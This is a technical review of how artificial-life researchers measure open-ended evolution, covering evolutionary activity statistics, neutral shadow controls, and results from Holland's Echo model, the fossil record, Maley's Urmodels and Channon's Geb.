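# Measuring open-endedness and detecting runaway novelty in evolving systems

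## What open-ended evolution is and what a measure of it must do

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organisms instead of settling into a state where nothing fundamentally new appears. The term comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build evolving systems, mostly in software, to study life in general. The standard example is life on Earth, which shows no sign of running out of new forms after some four billion years. Artificial systems have done less well. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs that could evolve freely, with no explicit goal. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), an account of a workshop at the University of York, that every run eventually reached a standstill, after which new variants made no difference to survival.

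A measure of open-endedness should distinguish these two histories using the record of a run. This has proved hard, partly because researchers disagree about what to look for. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) starts from a rough definition, the ability to "continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". The "and/or" reflects a disagreement about whether open-endedness requires novelty, complexity or both.

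### The parts of an evolving system

Evolution needs reproduction, variation and selection, but not DNA. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) use this to argue in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that human culture evolves too. For the same reason, a computer can run evolution.

A population is all the individuals alive at one time. Imagine a population of 1,000 small computer programs, each a string of 100 zeros and ones. The string is the program's genotype, the description that passes from parent to offspring. The program's phenotype is what it does when it runs. A mutation is a copying error, such as a 0 that turns into a 1. Fitness is the number of offspring that an individual of a given type tends to leave. When phenotypes differ in fitness, the fitter types become more common, a process called selection. A trait that has spread through selection is an adaptation.

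Types can also become common by luck. If the computer happens to pick one program for copying five times in a row, its string becomes more common without being any better than the rest. Biologists call this drift. It makes evolution harder to measure, because drift alone will produce change, new strings and even long-lived lineages.

The step from genotype to phenotype also complicates measurement. Taylor (2018) stresses in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* that a single mutation may leave behaviour unchanged or alter it completely. In his view, open-endedness depends on whether new adaptive phenotypes keep appearing. Genotypes are much easier to count, so a genotype count is usually a stand-in for the new phenotypes that researchers care about.

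### The hallmarks

The York workshop met in July 2015, and its participants drew two conclusions that later work has mostly kept. There is more than one kind of open-ended evolution, and the observable signs of it (the hallmarks) are a separate matter from the mechanisms that cause them. A huge space of possible genotypes, for example, may be a precondition of open-endedness, but it is not a sign that a run has it. The usual hallmarks are these:

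- Continuing change: the make-up of the population keeps shifting.
- Continuing novelty: types or adaptations appear that the run has not had before.
- Growing complexity, either of the most complex individuals (the average may stay put) or of the interactions between individuals, as when a food web becomes more tangled.
- Growing diversity: more types exist side by side.
- New levels of individual: groups of things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as a whole, as cells do in an animal. Biologists call such an event a major transition.

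Some of these depend on others. Emily Dolson, whose group later built the MODES toolbox of measures, pointed out at York that a system without change cannot have novelty, and that neither complexity nor diversity can keep growing without novelty. The list is also incomplete, since Taylor and colleagues include the evolution of evolvability, in which the capacity to evolve improves.

In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) object that the York categories overlap, since a new kind of entity may exist because of a new adaptation and may also be more complex than its ancestors. Their shorter list consists of interesting new entities and interactions, evolvability, major transitions, and shifts in meaning, such as changes in what online photo tags mean. The seven of them reached no consensus on the best way to categorise open-endedness, and they expect others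 to replace the list.

Whether a particular system counts as open-ended depends on which hallmark is chosen. Guillaume Beslon argued at York that major transitions are central to open-ended evolution and that biology cannot keep producing them, because each transition makes individuals larger and fewer, and beneficial mutations spread less easily in small populations. David Ackley took this argument to its limit, a finite world containing one individual that lives forever. By Beslon's standard, life on Earth is not open-ended. Wolfgang Banzhaf held that unbounded novelty is enough and that nobody should demand unbounded complexity in a finite universe. Alastair Channon, who built Geb, an evolving world of simulated agents, also left complexity out of the definition, but he did so in order that researchers could still ask whether open-ended evolution causes it.

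### Why counting new things is not enough

The obvious measure is a count of things the run has never produced before. We can switch selection off in the earlier example of 1,000 programs. In each generation, the computer then picks parents at random, regardless of what their strings contain, copies them, and flips one random bit in each copy.

There are $2^{100}$ possible strings, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Once the population has moved away from its starting point, nearly every copy is a string that has not appeared before in the run. (About one copy in a hundred undoes its parent's flip and restores the grandparent.) A million generations produce a billion copies, less than one part in $10^{21}$ of the possible strings. Even at a million new strings a second, producing them all would take about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years. The counter therefore rises almost linearly throughout any practical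 run, even though the population adapts to nothing.

A measure therefore needs to subtract what luck alone would have produced. Requiring that the new things be adaptations does this, but is not enough. Channon's counterexample at York was a population of strings that can grow, in a world where longer strings leave more offspring. Every extra bit is a new adaptation, without end, yet nobody would call this a model of the biosphere. Channon proposed also requiring a sustained rise in accumulated adaptive success, which leaves the problem of how to measure success.

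Adding complexity and diversity to the requirements is not enough either. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* describes a model that Arend Hintze published in 2019. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a path encoded in its genome with three symbols: left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, but fewer the more other agents cross the same square, which favours paths that others don't take. Hintze measured complexity as the size of a genome after standard file compression, and diversity as the average number of single-symbol edits between genomes from different runs. Both grew exponentially, but the agents still only wandered around a grid, and Hintze himself found their behaviour underwhelming.

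A genome of fixed length has a maximum compressed size, so exponential growth in that score must come mostly from longer genomes. This makes the model worryingly similar to Channon's growing strings. Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity. Taylor answers that reaching some threshold of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra had complex and diverse programs early on, and people began studying open-endedness because it then came to a standstill.

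### Kinds of novelty

A classification of novelty makes it easier to state what Hintze's agents lack. Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty by how much an observer must revise to describe the new thing. The observer has a model of the system (a description of what is in it) and a meta-model (the concepts available for such descriptions). Taylor's examples include virtual creatures that evolve bodies in a simulated world.

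| Kind of novelty | What the observer must change | Example among virtual creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing; the current model already covers it | Limbs of a length not seen before |
| Expansive | The model, using concepts already in the meta-model | Walking on legs, where creatures only slithered before |
| Transformational | The meta-model, which needs a new concept | Flight, where creatures only moved on the ground |

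Taylor's scheme adapts one by Banzhaf's group, who called the three kinds of novelty variation, innovation and emergence, as Stepney and Beslon (2016) report in *Open-Endedness*. Banzhaf's group judges novelty against the observer's current model, so only the first major transition counts as a conceptual break. Taylor uses the observer's initial model instead, so every later transition counts too. Unlike Banzhaf's group, he also accepts an endless supply of exploratory novelty as a form of open-endedness, because a fixed space of possibilities may be so large that evolution could not visit all its adaptive points within the lifetime of the universe. Such a system is open-ended in practice, even if it does not meet a mathematical definition.

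Hintze's model is exploratory only. Its three symbols stand for three actions, and the grid has no physics through which a new arrangement of symbols could produce a new ability. The random strings are also exploratory, but they don't meet even Taylor's generous standard because nothing in them is adaptive.

The classification also shows a general weakness of counting, which is that someone has to choose the categories before the run. Packard and colleagues ask how anyone could then recognise a new kind of thing. A program that counts single cells, for example, will count the first many-celled animal as a clump of cells. The common workaround is to define an enormous space of possible entities and start the population in a small part of it, which works until the population has used up the space. Most of the systems discussed at York were producing novelty within categories defined in advance,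 and Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear whether any of them had produced a new kind of thing.

### Whether open-endedness can be quantified

Packard's group used the word "interesting" in their first category and admitted that it makes the category vague and subjective. Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros had already noted the subjectivity at a workshop in 2016. A sceptic could argue that if open-endedness means an ongoing supply of interesting novelty, and what counts as interesting depends on the observer, then no formula can establish that a system is open-ended.

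This goes too far, but it is partly right. A measure can replace "interesting" with a property that anyone can check. The evolutionary activity statistics, the oldest measures in the field, use persistence, so a thing counts if it lasts. In a study of patents that Packard and colleagues describe, Bedau and co-authors counted a new cluster of technologies as interesting if a learning algorithm that processed the stream of patents could detect it as statistically significant. Both approaches give definite numbers. But in both, somebody chose the property, and a critic who finds some long-lived things dull has not made a mistake. Because that judgment is subjective, no single number can be one that every observer must accept.

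Another response is to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) places systems on a scale from "definitely-not-open-ended", which have none of the relevant features, to "very-strongly-open-ended". This suits the York hallmarks, since a system can show some and lack others, but it does not produce a ranking by itself. Someone must still decide how much weight to give each hallmark before comparing, for example, a system that has growing diversity but no major transitions with one that has major transitions but no growing diversity.

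*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) describes the definition of open-ended evolution as still debated and calls for robust metrics. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also finds no full consensus and counts only two main suites of measures so far.

### What an operator would want to know

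When the operator of an evolving system asks whether it is open-ended, they are combining three questions that can have different answers. Is the system still producing anything new? Will it stop doing so? Are the new things outside the intended scope, meaning the range of capabilities and behaviours that the operator planned for and tested?

An operator can use a measure to determine from the record so far whether a run is still producing anything new, but must first specify what counts as new and what chance alone would have produced.

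Whether it will stop is harder to establish, because no finite run can prove that a quantity grows forever. Taylor and colleagues recommend the more modest claim that a measure kept rising up to a stated generation, or that its ceiling rose when the operator enlarged the population or the world. They also suggest fitting curves with and without a ceiling to the data and testing which fits better. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, a power law, which has no ceiling, fits the growth of fitness best. This is good evidence about the generations in the data but weaker evidence about later ones, since a slow power law and a curve that flattens out at a high level can stay close together for a long time. People at York disagreed even about the starting assumption. Some would presume that an artificial system is unbounded until somebody finds what limits it,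 while others thought that existing systems lack something essential.

Whether a system stays within scope depends on its operator as much as on the system, and none of the hallmarks measures this. The random strings stay new practically forever but never leave the scope, because the programmer expected strings of 100 bits. A system about to stop producing anything new might still leave it by evolving a program that reads files its operator meant to keep closed. Taylor's kinds of novelty don't correspond to scope either. Unusually long limbs may lie outside anything the operator tested even though they are merely exploratory, while the operator may have been hoping for flight, which is transformational.

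In this report, "runaway novelty" means the continued production of new kinds beyond the system's intended scope. It is not a standard term in the literature. To detect it, an operator needs a measure of novelty and a written account of what the system was supposed to do.

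## Evolutionary activity in the Echo model and the fossil record

Evolutionary activity statistics began as a way to tell useful new genes from useless ones. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, tested the idea on simulated bugs that search for food on a 128 by 128 grid. A bug senses one of four food levels on its own square and on each of the four next to it, so it can meet $4^5 = 1{,}024$ different situations. Its genome has one gene for each situation, which sets how far and in what direction the bug moves. Moving uses up food, and a bug that runs out dies.

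Bedau and Packard attached a counter to each of these genes. The counter starts at zero and rises by one each time the bug makes the move that the gene codes for. Offspring inherit the count along with the gene, unless the gene mutates, which resets the count to zero. The count can therefore accumulate over many generations. A high count is good evidence that the gene is useful, because a gene whose moves use up more food than they find tends to die out with the bugs that carry it. Survival alone is weaker evidence, since a gene that no bug ever uses does its carriers no harm and can persist for a long time.

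Most mutant genes disappear while their counts are still low. The counts of useful genes keep climbing, and on a chart of counts against time a group of such genes appears as a band moving upwards, which Bedau and Packard call an activity wave. They inspected the chart and picked a threshold $u_0$ of 75 uses, which few genes outside a wave ever reached. If $P(t,u)$ is the share of all genes at time $t$ that have a count of at least $u$, their measure of evolutionary activity is

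$$A(t) = -\left.\frac{\partial P(t,u)}{\partial u}\right|_{u=u_0}$$

Counts are whole numbers, so in practice this is the share of genes whose count is exactly 75 at that moment. It stays above zero as long as new waves keep arriving at the threshold. The measure doesn't detect extinctions, because a wave that dies out has usually passed the threshold long before.

### Counting age instead of use

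In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) counted age rather than how often genes were used, which can't be counted in extinct animals, so that the same statistics would work on simulations and fossils. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) combined this count with a measure of new arrivals and sorted evolving systems into three classes.

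Their unit of counting is the component. In a simulation they used whole genotypes, and in the fossil record they used taxonomic families, which are groups of related species such as the cats or the grasses. Each component $i$ has an activity counter

$$a_i(t)=\sum_{k\le t}\Delta_i(k),\qquad \Delta_i(k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at time } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

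which is simply its age. The counter also has to drop to zero when the component goes extinct, or extinct components would count as present. Bedau and colleagues wrote that rule into their 1997 formula but left it out of the 1998 one.

Four statistics follow from the counters. The last column gives their values for a system with three components, aged 5, 3 and 1.

| Statistic | Formula | Example |
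|---|---|---|
| Diversity: how many components exist | $D(t)=\#\{i : a_i(t)>0\}$ | 3 |
| Total cumulative activity: the sum of their ages | $A_{\text{cum}}(t)=\sum_i a_i(t)$ | 9 |
| Mean activity: the average age | $\bar{A}_{\text{cum}}(t)=A_{\text{cum}}(t)/D(t)$ | 3 |
| New activity: the ages inside a window from $a_0$ to $a_1$, divided by diversity | $A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t)$ | 1, for a window of 2 to 4 |

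The window is meant to include components that have only recently lasted long enough to count as useful. In the example, the component aged 1 is still too young and the one aged 5 reached that point earlier, so only the one aged 3 contributes, giving $3/3 = 1$.

Suppose that no component is born or dies for the next four steps. The ages become 9, 7 and 5. Mean activity rises from 3 to 7 and keeps rising by one per step, but new activity falls to zero because the youngest component has left the window. Bedau (1999), in *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution*, describes this as a difference between extent and intensity. Extent, measured by total and mean activity, is how much adaptive success has built up, and it can be very high in a system that has stopped evolving. Intensity, measured by new activity, is how fast new adaptations are arriving.

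Bedau and colleagues also write new activity as an integral that leaves out the factor $a$, which matters for reproducing their 1998 results. The integral gives the share of components inside the window (1/3 in the example) instead of their summed ages divided by diversity. Their Echo graphs have a scale of 0 to 0.4, which suggests that they plotted the share, since summed ages would have given values in the thousands.

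Activity can also be based on quantities other than age. For example, Standish (2000), in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, measured a species' activity by its population size. The advantage of age is that it requires only the dates when a component appeared and disappeared, which is about all that the fossil record supplies.

### Holland's Echo

Echo is a simulated ecosystem designed by John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computing. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann had asked Holland for a model of how natural selection creates complex structures, according to *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?* (Smith and Bedau, 2000). Bedau and colleagues chose Echo because it seemed an especially promising candidate for complex adaptive evolution.

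Everything in Echo consists of letters. The world supplies a fixed quantity of each letter as food at every time step, and an agent's genome is a set of short strings of the same letters. An agent collects letters in a reservoir and reproduces when it has enough of them to copy its genome. From time to time it must also give up some letters as a tax, which represents the resources needed to stay alive, and it dies if it has too few.

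Some of the strings are tags, which other agents can see, and others are conditions, which they can't. Two agents fight if one's combat condition matches the start of one of the other's tags, and the winner takes the loser's letters. If both trading conditions match, the agents swap their surplus of one letter. If their mating conditions match, they exchange parts of their genomes. Holland did not program in a fitness score, and how well an agent does depends on which other agents are around.

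Tags and conditions make fairly intricate ecologies possible. In *The Ecology of Echo*, Hraber, Jones and Forrest started runs with three types of agent modelled on caterpillars, ants and parasitic flies. The flies attack the caterpillars, the ants attack the flies, and the caterpillars give the ants nectar in return. Echo was a reasonable candidate among the artificial systems of the 1990s to keep producing new relationships of this kind.

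### The neutral shadow

A genotype in Echo can last a long time by luck. Bedau and colleagues measured how much activity luck produces by pairing each run with a neutral shadow, a second population in which selection is random.

Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the program picks a random member of the shadow population to be the parent of a new shadow creature. The child inherits its parent's genotype unless a mutation gives it one that has never existed before. Mutations occur at the same rate as in Echo. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, the program removes a random shadow creature. Shadow creatures do not eat, fight, trade or have a location, and their genotypes are only labels. The shadow population does not affect Echo.

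A label in the shadow can become old or common only by chance, so Bedau and colleagues subtracted the shadow's new and mean activity from Echo's. If what remained was negligible or negative, they treated it as zero. The correction is specific to each run, which makes it stricter than the earlier neutral model of Hraber and colleagues, in which agents interacted at random. It does keep one trace of adaptation, because the births and deaths that the shadow copies depend on how well the agents in Echo are doing. (The MODES toolbox later used a simpler filter, which counts a genotype only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later.)

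The shadow also determines the window for new activity. Bedau and colleagues plotted how common each value of the activity counters was during a run, for both Echo and its shadow. The shadow has more low values because its genotypes come and go at random, while Echo has more high values because selection preserves well-adapted genotypes. The two curves cross at an activity $a'$ that is equally common in both.

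In one published run of five million time steps, the curves crossed at $a' = 2.1 \times 10^5$. The window extends to either side of the crossing by 5% of the distance to the highest activity in either population:

$$a_0,\,a_1 = a' \mp 0.05\,(a_{\max}-a')$$

This gave a window from $1.7 \times 10^5$ to $2.5 \times 10^5$, which implies that the oldest genotype lasted about a million steps. A genotype had to survive for roughly 4% of the run before it contributed to new activity. Another run, with different settings and only 100,000 steps, had a window from 6,400 to 6,800. The two windows differ so much that a genotype aged 50,000 would be well past the second but far too young for the first.

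This procedure is much better than choosing a threshold by eye, as Bedau and Packard did in 1992, but an age in the window is still weak evidence about any single genotype. Luck and adaptation explain an age at the crossing point equally well, and luck is the better explanation in the lower half of the window. The method depends on Echo having clearly more new activity than its shadow over the whole run.

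### Which settings gave which class

The 1998 classification combines the three statistics as follows.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Systems that Bedau and colleagues put there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadows; Echo with mutation near 0 or near 1; Echo with interaction and tax both near 0 |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with mutation from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$, interaction from 0.5 to 1 and tax from 0.15 to 0.4 |
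| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian period |

It may seem odd that class 3 requires a bounded mean. The reason is that total activity equals diversity times mean activity, so the total keeps growing if diversity does. A steadily rising mean is often a bad sign, as in the example of the three components that nothing ever replaced. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations are logically possible and that some systems appear to show them. But whenever they had run a system for long enough and corrected for chance, it fell into one of the three classes. (Later work split class 3 into subclasses and used the median as well as the mean.)

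The Echo experiments varied the mutation rate and the probability of interaction from 0 to 1, and the tax from 0 to 0.45. With almost no mutation, a single genotype fills the population nearly all the time. Its age rises by one per step, but so does the age of the single genotype in the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's activity from Echo's leaves nothing. With a mutation rate near 1, almost every child has a new genotype, so even an excellent genotype cannot spread, and Echo's activity again resembles its shadow's. Both extremes therefore belong in class 1.

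Echo also falls into class 1 when interaction and tax are both very low, whatever the mutation rate. A typical run with a mutation rate of 0.01, an interaction probability of 0.05 and a tax of 0.01 had no new activity, and its mean activity was about the same as the shadow's. This is probably because agents that rarely meet and are taxed very little are under little selection. At the same mutation rate, a run with an interaction probability of 0.85 and a tax of 0.15 had new activity and mean activity well above the shadow's, which puts it in class 2. Diversity levelled off at every setting, so no run of Echo reached class 3.

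Smith and Bedau later examined what was evolving in such runs, using an interaction rate and a tax that appear to lie within the class 2 range. In one run, nearly all the agents traded the letter *a* with one another. A genotype with four copies of *a* gave way to one with five, and then to one with six by about step 31,000. The extra copies helped the agents by delaying reproduction, because reproducing is dangerous in Echo. They gave the agents no new ability. An agent with five copies of the scarce letter needs ten in its reservoir to reproduce. It spends five on the child's genome and then splits the rest, leaving three for itself and two for the child. Any agent that is taxed while holding fewer than five dies immediately, so agents that reproduce less often live longer, and the world can support more of them.

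At higher mutation rates, outbreaks of fighting sometimes wiped out the traders. A new trading population then formed, in one case around a different letter, and went through the same progression. Smith and Bedau concluded that Echo lacks the diverse, hierarchically organised groups that Holland had hoped for. The positive new activity in class 2 was therefore real adaptation, but much of it came from adding one more copy of a letter. In Taylor's terms, these additions were exploratory novelty, and the activity statistics cannot show that they are less interesting than a new kind of relationship.

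Diversity in Echo is also limited, so the model could hardly have reached class 3. Every agent has exactly one genotype, so there can never be more genotypes than agents, and a fixed food supply limits the number of agents. In one stretch that Smith and Bedau analysed, the average population was about 65.

Bedau and colleagues had considered a similar objection in 1997, when they found no long-term growth in two simpler models, Evita and Bugs. They agreed that limited resources might have stopped the growth, but reported that adding resources made no significant difference to the pattern. They thought the models lacked organisms that create opportunities for other organisms, as those in the biosphere do. That may well be right, but a class 2 result for a small world cannot show it, because the ceiling on the population is enough to produce that result. Enlarging the world to see whether the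 ceiling rises, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, would be a better test.

### Why the fossil record came out as class 3

Bedau and colleagues used two fossil data sets. Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Both list the geological stages in which each family first and last appears, and a standard time scale converts these stages into millions of years. The researchers were more interested in species, but records of families are far more complete. They started with the Cambrian period, which began about 570 million years ago on that scale, because earlier fossils are too scarce.

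Diversity grew in both collections despite several mass extinctions, which are visible in the curves. In 1997, Bedau and colleagues described this growth as faster than linear. Mean activity rose roughly linearly into the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago, and had no clear trend afterwards. New activity was positive throughout, and together these patterns are the signature of class 3.

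Unlike Echo's genotypes, the fossil families were not compared with a neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues argued that the fossil record already filters out badly adapted families, since these would probably die out before leaving a trace. They therefore placed the window for new activity at the bottom of the age range, so that a family counted as soon as it appeared. Their argument rests on a large assumption, because whether an animal leaves fossils also depends on whether it has a shell and where it lived, and lineages can last through drift.

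Even a shadow would not have helped with the most important statistic, diversity, which separates class 3 from class 2 and is the only one the method never corrects for chance. A shadow of the fossil record would copy the dates when families appeared and went extinct but shuffle which families these events happened to, so it would contain exactly as many families at every moment as the real record. The growth in diversity may be a result of adaptation, but these statistics cannot establish that.

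It is also uncertain how much of the growth in fossil diversity is real. Recent rocks have yielded more fossils than old ones, a bias known as the "pull of the present". This bias makes diversity appear to rise towards today, the same trend that put the biosphere in class 3. Bedau and colleagues noted the problem and left it to future work.

They had raised a further doubt in the 1997 paper. The curve of total activity in the fossil record resembles the early part of the curve from their Bugs model, before it levelled off. The biosphere might be in a similar but very long initial phase. If so, it belongs to class 2, and its activity has not yet had time to level off.

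### What "unbounded" means in the definition

In ordinary mathematics a quantity is unbounded if it eventually exceeds any number one cares to name. Bedau and colleagues ask for more. A statistic $f(t)$ is unbounded in their sense only if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\sup f(t)}{t}>0$$

where $\sup f(t)$ is best read as the highest value reached up to time $t$. The statistic has to keep growing at least in proportion to time.

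Suppose a system gains one component every thousand steps and loses none. The ratio of diversity to time settles at 0.001, so diversity counts as unbounded. Now suppose diversity grows as the square root of time. It reaches 1,000 after a million steps and a million after $10^{12}$ steps, and it will pass any ceiling in a long enough run. But the ratio is $\sqrt{t}/t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, which shrinks towards zero, so diversity counts as bounded. The same is true of logarithmic growth and of any power law with an exponent below 1.

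Class 2 thus includes both systems that stop diversifying and systems that diversify forever at a falling rate, so a class 2 result does not show that a system will stop producing new things.

The definition of "positive" has a similar consequence. New activity is positive if its average over the whole run stays above zero in the limit:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\int_0^t f(s)\,ds>0$$

Suppose a system has a burst of new activity of size 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The bursts never stop, but only 20 occur in the first million steps. The average per step tends to zero, so by this definition the system has no new activity.

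The growth required of mean activity is also the fastest possible, because no component can be older than the system and average age can therefore rise at most in proportion to time. It rises that fast in the long run only if the average age of the components present is, at least from time to time, about a fixed fraction of the length of the run. An unbounded mean therefore points to old components that newer ones have not displaced, which is another reason to expect a bounded mean in a system that keeps replacing its parts.

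Taken literally, these conditions mean that no system on a finite planet or a finite computer can belong to class 3. A finite record cannot show whether the conditions hold, so in practice Bedau and colleagues judged from the graphs whether the trends would continue.

### Choosing the components

Researchers have to choose which components to count before they start, so the count misses new kinds of component. Bedau and colleagues call this the "emergence" problem. They did not think it was serious for fossils, because biologists had classified them in hindsight, or for existing simulations, because their builders understood them well enough.

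They also argued that a major innovation at one level should leave traces at others. When multicellular life arose, for example, many new cell types would have appeared, and a count of cell types would have shown a surge of activity. Since Echo's genotypes showed no such surge, they inferred that probably nothing was happening at a higher level either.

Bedau and Packard's 1992 paper describes a counterexample, a population in which sexual reproduction brings existing genes together in useful new combinations. The combinations spread while each single gene stays as common as before, so counters on single genes register nothing. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which counters on individual DNA letters can indicate evolution where there is none, because stretches of DNA that do nothing change rapidly while the working genes stay the same. Traces at other levels are therefore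 likely in some cases and absent in others, so a lack of activity on the counters is weak evidence that nothing new has emerged. This matters most for runaway novelty, because the operator has probably not set up a counter for a kind of thing they did not anticipate.

Despite these problems, the 1998 paper gave artificial life a test that anyone could try to pass. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system was in class 3 and ranked building one among the field's highest priorities. In 2001 Channon reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test, and responded by looking for weaknesses in the test.

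## Geb and the toy models that passed the activity test

Two years before Channon's announcement, Maley claimed in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) that two very simple models had reached class 3. He took their success as a sign that open-ended evolution must involve more than what the activity test measures.

Maley first changed one condition. The 1998 version of class 3 requires diversity to keep growing, but every artificial world eventually fills up. He argued that life on Earth is still far from its own limit, since most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused. He considered it fair to compare life on Earth with an artificial system that is still filling its world, so he stopped each run before the world was full.

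### Maley's four models

The models, which Maley called Urmodels, all use a grid of 256 by 256 squares. Each square holds at most one species, which is a string of 32 bits. Each distinct string is a component. Each run starts with a single species. Maley averaged his results over 50 runs.

Urmodel 1 has no selection. At every step each species copies itself into the empty squares beside it, and each copy flips one bit. The occupied area spreads as a diamond and covers half the grid after about 128 steps, when Maley stops the run.

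In Urmodel 2, neighbouring species compete for squares, and the species whose string differs most from its competitors' wins. The idea is that species with different needs compete less. Only one copy in ten now mutates.

Urmodel 3 gives evolution a fixed target. Every square has a fixed 32-bit "host" string, and the evolving species are parasites that score a point for each bit that matches the host. The first parasite matches none of the bits. A new parasite displaces a neighbour if it would score at least as well as the neighbour on that square's host, but an attempt to invade a host that has never had a parasite succeeds only one time in ten.

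Urmodel 4 lets the hosts evolve too. Parasites still gain from matching, and hosts now gain from not matching, so any string that becomes common soon becomes a target.

| Model | Selection | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmodel 1 | None | Growing | Same as shadow | Same as shadow |
| Urmodel 2 | For being unlike the neighbours | Growing | Sinking towards zero | Growing |
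| Urmodel 3 | For matching fixed hosts | Growing | Rising, but below the shadow's | Growing |
| Urmodel 4 | For matching, or escaping, an evolving partner | Growing | Positive, above the shadow's | Bounded, below the shadow's |

Maley counted Urmodels 3 and 4 as unbounded, and Urmodel 4 has the same signature as the fossil record. But he thought nobody would accept Urmodel 3 as open-ended. Its niches come from the programmer rather than the organisms, and nothing it produces could surprise anyone, since the best possible parasite is a copy of its host and can be known before the run starts. He wanted a test that also required the organisms to create niches and, once there was a usable measure of complexity, required growth in the complexity of the most complex organisms. He also suspected that many existing models would reach class 3 if researchers measured them only while they were growing.

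In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon rejected both claims. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow. Maley expected the two curves to cross if the run continued, but Channon saw no reason they should. Urmodel 4 had a lower mean than its shadow. Maley had also examined both models only during their initial growth.

By the rules of the 1998 test, Channon is right. A statistic that doesn't exceed the shadow's counts as zero, which puts Urmodel 3 in class 1 and leaves Urmodel 4 with a combination (positive new activity, zero mean) that fits none of the classes. Urmodel 4 nevertheless points to a real fault in counting age. In an arms race, a good mutation spreads quickly and provokes the response that kills it, so well-adapted components can die younger than random ones. Maley suggested counting components that are common while still young:

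$$A_{\text{new}}(t)=\#\{i : p_i(t)>p_0 \text{ and } a_i(t)<k_0\}$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the number of copies of component $i$, and the thresholds $p_0$ and $k_0$ come from the shadow. This count would register a rapid spread even if the component vanished soon afterwards.

### The world of Geb

Channon built Geb so that all selection would come from what agents do to one another. It has no food and no fitness score. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) describes it in full. The world is a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges join, and it holds up to 400 agents, one per square. An agent can mate with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn left, turn right or move forward. A child appears in the square beyond the partner, or replaces the partner if that square is occupied.

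A neural network controls each agent and grows during the agent's life, from three neurons to as many as 20. The genotype is a string of bits that encodes growth rules. Each rule applies to neurons with a certain label and specifies which neurons replace them and how to connect the new ones. Labels also determine what a neuron does. For example, an output neuron whose label begins with 100 triggers killing, and one whose label begins with 01 triggers mating. Input neurons receive signals from output neurons with matching labels in nearby agents, so agents' networks respond to each other directly. Mating cuts two genotypes at positions one bit apart and combines parts of each, which allows genotypes to lengthen. It then flips one bit.

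In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to kill and mate. Its members kept one another turning with their signals. Rebels then appeared whose input neurons matched those signals, and they used the signals to turn towards a circling agent and attack it. Channon could say little about later species except that they shared features with the old ones but were different. He tried and failed to understand many of the networks, and turned to the activity statistics for evidence that evolution was continuing.

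### Choosing what to count

Channon counted as components in Geb only the growth rules that an agent's network uses, so a component is roughly an active gene. He ignored the part of each rule that names the new neurons, since it often changes without consequence. Whole genotypes would have been a poor choice of component because many mutations have no effect on the network, yet each would start a new count at zero.

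This choice settled part of the result in advance. With at most 20 neurons per agent and 400 agents, the number of different genes in use has to level off, so Geb could pass only through its mean activity. The 1998 table had no row for such a system, although a footnote acknowledged the possibility. Channon added the missing rows:

| Subclass | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
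| 3a | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3b | Bounded | Positive | Unbounded |
| 3c | Unbounded | Positive | Unbounded |

The fossil record belongs to class 3a. A system with a rising mean but no new activity belongs to class 1, because its old components are only getting older. Bedau later changed his numbering, so class numbers in later work, such as Skusa and Bedau's *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2003), may not match these.

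### The 2001 result

Channon ran Geb 20 times, each time with a shadow, and every 1,000 steps he recorded which genes were present. The shadow agents had real genotypes and went through the same crossover and mutation, unlike Echo's, which were only labels. The run he published as typical lasted six million steps and contained more than 580 million births.

The standard method for placing the new-activity window gave a crossing point of about 142,000 steps, but by the end of the run genes of that age were common in the shadow too. Channon therefore raised the window to 280,000–320,000 steps. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's activity values lay above the bottom of this window, while about 27% of Geb's lay above the top. The change made Geb's result less favorable, since it lowered new activity early in the run.

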